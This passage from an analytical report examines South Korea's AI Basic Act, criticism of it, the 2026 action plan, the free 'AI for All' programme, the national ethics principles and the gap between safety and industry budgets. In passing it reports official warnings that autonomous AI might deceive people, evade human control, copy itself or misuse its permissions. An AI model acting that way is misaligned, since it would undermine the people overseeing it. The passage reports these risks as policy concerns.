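By January 2026 many reports called the Act the world's first general law on AI, although the ministry had called it the second when it passed. Both can be true. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, a US government page, ranks South Korea second to adopt such a law, while Kim's *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law* ranks it first to enforce one. The EU adopted its law earlier but is applying it in stages, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

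Whether South Korea was first depends on how much a law must cover to be "comprehensive". Park notes that Peru passed an AI law in July 2023, with detailed rules that took effect on the same day as South Korea's Act, and that Italy's AI law took effect in October 2025. Fines under South Korea's Act were on hold, so "first to enforce" means only that the whole law was in force.

Officials also described the safety duties for the most advanced AI as a world first, but in its November release the ministry had justified its threshold by citing the EU's law, which uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a Californian law that uses 10<sup>26</sup>. South Korea therefore did not invent the approach, though it may be the first single country with such a rule.

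### The ministry's explanation and a newspaper report

Jie reported in the Korea Herald on 22 January, the same day as the ministry's press release, that the government knew of no domestic service that currently counted as high-impact, though fully autonomous vehicles might later. No model fell under the safety rule either, so the two strictest parts of the Act applied to no systems on their first day. Digital Today's summary of the ministry's explanation is less revealing because it lists the fields and conditions for high-impact AI without mentioning how few systems they cover.

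The article is less reliable on enforcement, however. It says there will be no investigations during the grace period, but the ministry kept the right to investigate exceptional cases. It also says companies face fines only after ignoring an order, although failing to give advance notice can lead to a fine without one. It overlooks the EU's own computing threshold when it contrasts South Korea's technical thresholds with the EU's focus on particular uses.

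Jie quotes only Kim, who was more candid with reporters than the slogans suggest. "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect," he said, but because the country needed a basis for further discussion. Digital Today's article of the same day did quote an unnamed industry official, who said there was still much confusion about "who becomes subject to regulation".

### Objections and official replies

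#### ITIF

ITIF supported the Act's strategy and most of its industrial policy but argued that its duties "misdiagnose the risks of AI". It said that labels can easily be removed and do not stop fraud or disinformation, and that the amount of computing used to train a model does not reliably predict what it can do or how people will use it. It also argued that reports and risk plans show only that a company followed a procedure, which does not prove its system is safe. ITIF wanted voluntary standards for tracing the origin of content, measurable performance targets, and tests by the Korea AI Safety Institute after a system's release.

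The ministry defended labels as a minimum safeguard against the misuse of deepfakes. That claim has to be modest because the image generator's customers can remove a label without penalty. The decree partly addresses ITIF's criticism on computing by adding conditions about technology and risk. ITIF's alternative would come after a model's release, a weakness it shares with the institute's existing tests. ITIF's complaint that the Act holds foreign companies to stricter rules seems overstated, as Article 36 requires a local representative but no higher standard of safety. ITIF got the grace period it recommended, though the ministry had already been planning one.

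#### Start-ups

Lee cites a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey in which 98 percent of 101 local AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The final decree was not out yet, so the result probably reflects uncertainty about the rules as well as their cost.

The ministry set up a support desk offering confidential and anonymous advice. On 28 January, it and the small business ministry briefed more than 200 people from AI start-ups. Asia Business Daily's *Promotion Over Regulation* quoted Lee Jinsu of the science ministry calling the Act "a law focused on promoting the industry, not on regulation". Cho Kyungwon of the small business ministry accepted that some start-ups might feel burdened. These measures give companies time and advice, but a start-up deciding what to build also needs to know whether the ministry will later treat the product as high-impact.

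#### The Stimson paper

Lee makes a similar point about high-impact AI and wants the ministry to define it for particular uses, together with the ministries that know each field. Lee also found that the government had still not set up the AI policy centre that the Act provides for. Unlike the start-ups, Lee wants stronger enforcement, with a timetable for phasing in penalties instead of a longer grace period. Lee also wants higher fines, because 30 million won means little to a medium-sized or large company.

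Officials told reporters that the government might extend the grace period, depending on international standards and the market. Clearer definitions would help companies plan and make it easier for the ministry to justify a penalty.

#### Civil society and people affected by AI

Four groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, issued joint statements on the draft rules in September 2025 and on the Act in January 2026. In the title of the second, as translated by Park, they accused the Act of turning "a Blind Eye to Citizens’ Safety and Human Rights". The groups wanted bans on certain uses of AI, as in the EU. In November, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Sangeun Lee, 2025) reported that civil society considered the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry thought it would harm competitiveness.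 The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, objected to postponing the Act's duties and asked the ministry to improve the decree.

Much of the dispute is about whom the Act protects. It distinguishes "users", who receive an AI product or service, from "affected persons", whose lives, safety or rights the product or service significantly affects. Park shows that the Act's duties mostly protect users, and that the ministry then counted many organisations that use AI as users too. In the hiring example, the employer that buys the program would be a user with a right to protection, and the job applicant would be an affected person. Park finds only one duty that protects affected persons, the impact assessment, and companies only have to try to carry it out.

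Park generally disagrees with the civil society groups about regulation. He opposes a single EU-style law for all sectors and accuses the ministry of choosing one partly to expand its own authority. The criticism is more convincing because he shares the groups' concern about affected people despite this disagreement. However, he is not neutral about the remedy, since he chaired the group whose draft became its prototype.

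Most of the ministry's replies addressed companies. The National AI Strategy Committee gave a more substantial answer in the final version of its action plan, released on 25 February 2026, where it told the ministry to amend the Act and its detailed rules. According to Park, the aim is to correct structural flaws in both, including the confusion over who must protect whom.

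## Public access, ethics and safety in the announcements of 2026

The instruction to amend the AI Basic Act was a small part of the National AI Strategy Committee's action plan, which sets government AI policy for 2026 to 2028. Later in 2026 the government promised everyone free AI services, issued national ethics principles and began work on a safety plan. Officials were more specific about the dangers of advanced AI than they had been in 2024, but they still devoted most of their announcements, and nearly all of the money, to industry.

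### The National AI Strategy Committee and its action plan

The committee started work on 8 September 2025, replacing the National AI Committee that Yoon had launched a year earlier. In the official English translation of the Act, the new committee is called the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026) reported that it drafted the plan in about 100 meetings over three months and approved it on 25 February 2026.

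The plan contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. It assigns the recommendations to particular ministries and agencies and sets deadlines for most of them. The science ministry leads on 121. Ministries must carry out 266 by the end of 2026, so outsiders will soon be able to check whether many of the recommendations were carried out.

The committee grouped the tasks into three "policy pillars" and twelve strategic fields:

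| Pillar | Fields |
|---|---|
| An ecosystem for AI innovation | "AI highway" (computing, data and security), next-generation technology, skilled people, AI models, regulatory reform |
| AI throughout the country | industry, public services, regions, culture, defence |
| A "global AI basic society" | the AI basic society (welfare, work and education), international initiatives |

None of the twelve fields is named for safety or trust. The closest is the AI highway, where three of the eleven tasks deal with security. They include these commitments:

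- By the end of 2026, the science ministry will set up a centre where companies share information about AI security threats, and a system for continuously checking South Korea's own AI models.
- By the same date, the science ministry and the privacy regulator will plan how to stop AI agents and robots from malfunctioning, misusing their permissions or getting round rules.
- By mid-2027, the National Intelligence Service will build a system for "red-teaming" public-sector AI, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.
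- The intelligence service will also work with other agencies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI. This item has no deadline.

Most of these measures protect against people who attack AI systems or use them as weapons. The measure on agents comes closest to addressing whether an AI system will itself behave as intended. There is no safety heading, but the committee made some commitments on trust in other fields, including the instruction to amend the Act.

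The committee also told the science ministry to found a "national superintelligence institute" by the end of 2026. The institute would develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches human abilities in all areas, and other technology that could change the balance of power in AI. The recommendation covers researchers, funding, independence and legislation. It does not mention safety, although loss of control is a serious concern with the kind of system the institute would try to build.

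On its first anniversary, the committee promised to make security a basic principle at every stage from a model's development to its operation. 박 (2026) reported in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다* that the committee also promised an AI model for defence and support for a defence AI law.

The committee's third full meeting, on 6 November, dealt with consistency between laws. It adopted a framework for all ministries to consult before proposing AI legislation and created seven task forces (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). Ha Jung-woo, the vice chair, wanted ministries to treat the AI Basic Act as central when they write or amend their own laws, which he said would make the rules predictable for companies and reassuring for the public. Consistent rules help companies plan, but their effect on public confidence depends on how much protection they give.

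### AI for All

"AI for All" (모두의 AI) is a programme to give every resident free AI services built mainly on South Korean models. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) described the plan in July. It includes a general chatbot and an agent that handles public services, from issuing certificates to applying for welfare. The government helps companies pay for computing, and at least 80 percent of the AI models they use must be domestic. One aim is to reduce the country's reliance on large foreign technology companies.

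Three consortia, whose members include SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, are developing the services. Han (2026) reported that people would be able to make bookings, submit applications and pay through the messaging app KakaoTalk, by phone call or by text message. Phone calls and text messages should help people who find apps difficult.

The government planned to spend 250 billion won on the 'AI for All' programme in 2027, according to *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year* (Han and Shin, 2026). Of this, 170 billion would pay for leasing processors, 50 billion for expanding the agents and 30 billion for direct support to the consortia.

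Reports of the programme's targets vary. In July, Kim and Han reported a target of 21 million users, and in September, Financial News' *AI for All to Launch This Year* (2026) gave 15 million. Han and Shin reported a nearer-term goal of 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026. These figures may refer to different dates or ways of counting, so any later claim that the programme met its target will need to specify which one.

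At the committee's November meeting, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, said the services were more than a chatbot and would introduce people to AI agents. ZDNet Korea reported that the consortia were preparing to launch in mid-December. On 2 December the ministry set the launch for the 15th, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). That leaves the companies about two weeks to reach 5 million monthly users, though the October trial may have given them a head start.

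#### Access as a right

In a July speech to business leaders, the *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Lee Jae Myung promised an "AI Universal Basic Society" that would better guarantee "the fundamental rights of every citizen", from education to healthcare. The argument is that AI is becoming a normal way to learn, get advice and deal with the state, so people who cannot afford it will find their existing rights harder to exercise.

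This is a good reason to provide access, but it does not create a right to AI. In its August ethics principles, the government also called for fair access to AI for everyone, but those principles are not legally binding. Residents could not use either text to demand better services if the new ones fail them.

Lee introduced AI for All in a different part of the speech, on creating new markets. He said the programme would help build "the world's most dynamic AI market" and increase demand for the whole industry. Supporting the industry can conflict with widening public access, because people who cannot afford a subscription would benefit most from the best available AI, but the rule on domestic models favours South Korean developers even if foreign models are better.

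The government does not seem to expect the free services to be enough for everyone. From March 2027, it will spend about 20 billion won on paid AI subscriptions for students, which universities will buy jointly, according to 안 (2026), *내년 3월부터 대학생 생성형 AI 공동구독…미래대응기금 200억 투입*. The stated reason is that advanced features now require payment, which puts poorer students and universities at a disadvantage. The article also describes joint buying as a response to a foreign subscription market in which suppliers have more power than buyers.

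In *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, Haggard (2026) pointed out that South Korea still had to build the capacity to evaluate how these systems affect hiring, credit and public services. Such evaluation matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent that fills in a welfare application wrongly could cause someone to miss a payment before they notice the mistake.

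### The national ethics principles

On 24 August 2026 the science ministry announced the final version of the country's AI ethics principles, which science and technology ministers had approved at a meeting. The principles revise guidelines from 2020. Money Today reported that the revision responded to the spread of generative AI and the arrival of agents and "physical AI", such as robots.

The principles are based on Article 27 of the AI Basic Act and apply to all fields. They set out three values (human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The ministries described the principles as voluntary norms with no legal force and declined to rank them, so a company that finds that safety conflicts with another principle has to work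 out the balance with the people concerned.

The preface names risks at three levels:

| Level | Risks in the preface |
|---|---|
| Person | Relying too much on AI; weaker human autonomy |
| Society | Unfair compensation for data and creative work; changes to jobs; disinformation that threatens democratic decisions |
| Humanity | Pressure on resources and the environment; effects on future generations |

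Loss of human control over AI is not among them, but the annex covers it under safety. There the ministries warn that more autonomous AI might deliberately deceive people, evade human control, or copy and spread itself regardless of what people intend. They also mention advanced cyberattacks and biological dangers. These examples closely resemble the ones on the Korea AI Safety Institute's website, but this document comes from the government as a whole.

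Their placement in the annex limits their effect. The ministries wrote that readers must not interpret the annex as adding new duties, and the principles are themselves voluntary. The main text advises that people should be able to intervene in an AI system where necessary, and that developers should try to keep it within its intended purpose and permissions. It does not mention the most serious danger these precautions might prevent.

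The principles do more for people affected by AI than the Act's notice duty, which protects only users. The annex calls for both groups to be able to know when AI is in use and what role it plays. A job applicant assessed by a hiring program would therefore have an ethical claim to that information, though still no claim under the notice duty.

Companies were wary even of voluntary principles. In a newspaper column, *AI Ethics and the 'Free Lunch'*, Cho (2026) explained that the government could turn them into checklists for companies and draw on them when revising the law. The first concern has some basis because the ministries promised a self-assessment checklist in the annex. Cho nevertheless considered the principles softer than they might seem.

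### Official statements on the most advanced AI

On 16 September, Bae posted on social media the government's clearest statement about the pace of AI development. 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지"*, reported his view that slowing down is different for a leading country than for one still catching up. Bae wrote that South Korea had "no room" to slow down and should speed up research and industrial use while putting effective safeguards in place. He acknowledged "hard-to-predict risks", along with concerns about investment, data and training models on the output of other models.

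The argument about catching up has some merit. If South Korea slowed down alone, American and Chinese companies would continue, and the country might lose the expertise it needs to test their models. But the same reasoning would let every country except the leader refuse to slow down. Bae's brakes were also mostly not yet in place: the institute tested models only after release, fines were on hold, and the Act's strictest safety duty had covered no known model in January.

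Two weeks later the science ministry announced work on a national plan for AI safety, due in December. *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026) lists the plan's three draft strategies: a national system for managing AI safety, a stronger response to the risks of advanced AI, and safer AI in daily life. The ministry said the risks of the most advanced AI were becoming real. Lee Jinsu, the official who had told start-ups in January that the Act was for promoting industry, now said it was time to strengthen the country's ability to respond to these risks.

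About 25 people from government, public institutes, South Korean and foreign AI companies, industry associations and the technical and legal professions would advise on the plan from October. The announcement did not mention the civil society groups that had criticised the Act, even though one of the three strategies concerns the public's daily life. A news search found no report by 6 December that the ministry had published the plan.

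In June the Korea AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with OpenAI to cooperate on safety in high-risk areas, as 김 reported. In July Bae announced an AI model for public-sector security, according to *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026). The government was therefore treating AI as both a source of cyberattacks and a defence against them.

Three web and news searches found no copy of the ethics principles on Korea Policy Briefing, although a start-up news site carries one. The portal collects ministries' releases automatically, so this is weak evidence that it lacks the principles. The searches did not cover the portal's columns, so they do not show whether any columnist there has written about AI safety.

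### Industry, access and safety compared

One way to compare the year's main texts is to take the headings that officials chose for themselves and sort them by subject.

| Text | Industry and technology | Access and public services | Safety, trust and rights | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action plan, 12 fields | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 (defence, diplomacy) |
| San Francisco Declaration, 4 pledges | 3 | 1, shared with safety | The same pledge | 0 |
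| Ethics principles, 7 principles | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The method is crude because it misses the security tasks inside the AI highway, and some headings could go in more than one column. The audience also matters, since a president seeking investment will naturally talk about business. Even so, the declaration is weighted heavily towards business over safety. In the English text, Lee used "market" or "markets" ten times. He used "safeguard" once, about the supply of chips, and "safe" once, in a sentence about sharing South Korea's experience of putting trustworthy AI into use.

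박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that the science ministry's proposed 2027 budget included 6.149 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust. The safety and trust category covers testing, red-teaming, deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments. Lee Ju-hee, a National Assembly member from the president's own Democratic Party, obtained the figures.

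The ratio is 224 to 1, compared with 36 to 1 in 2024. Safety spending would rise by 36 percent in 2027, but spending on performance and infrastructure would more than double. The planned budget for AI for All alone is about nine times the safety budget.

Some gap between the sums is to be expected, because processors cost far more than researchers. A single project to buy servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won, but the ratio would still be about 84 to 1 without it. The figures cover only one ministry. Bae put the whole government's proposed AI budget at 16.4 trillion won, and some of the remainder may pay for safety work elsewhere, such as the intelligence service's red-teaming.
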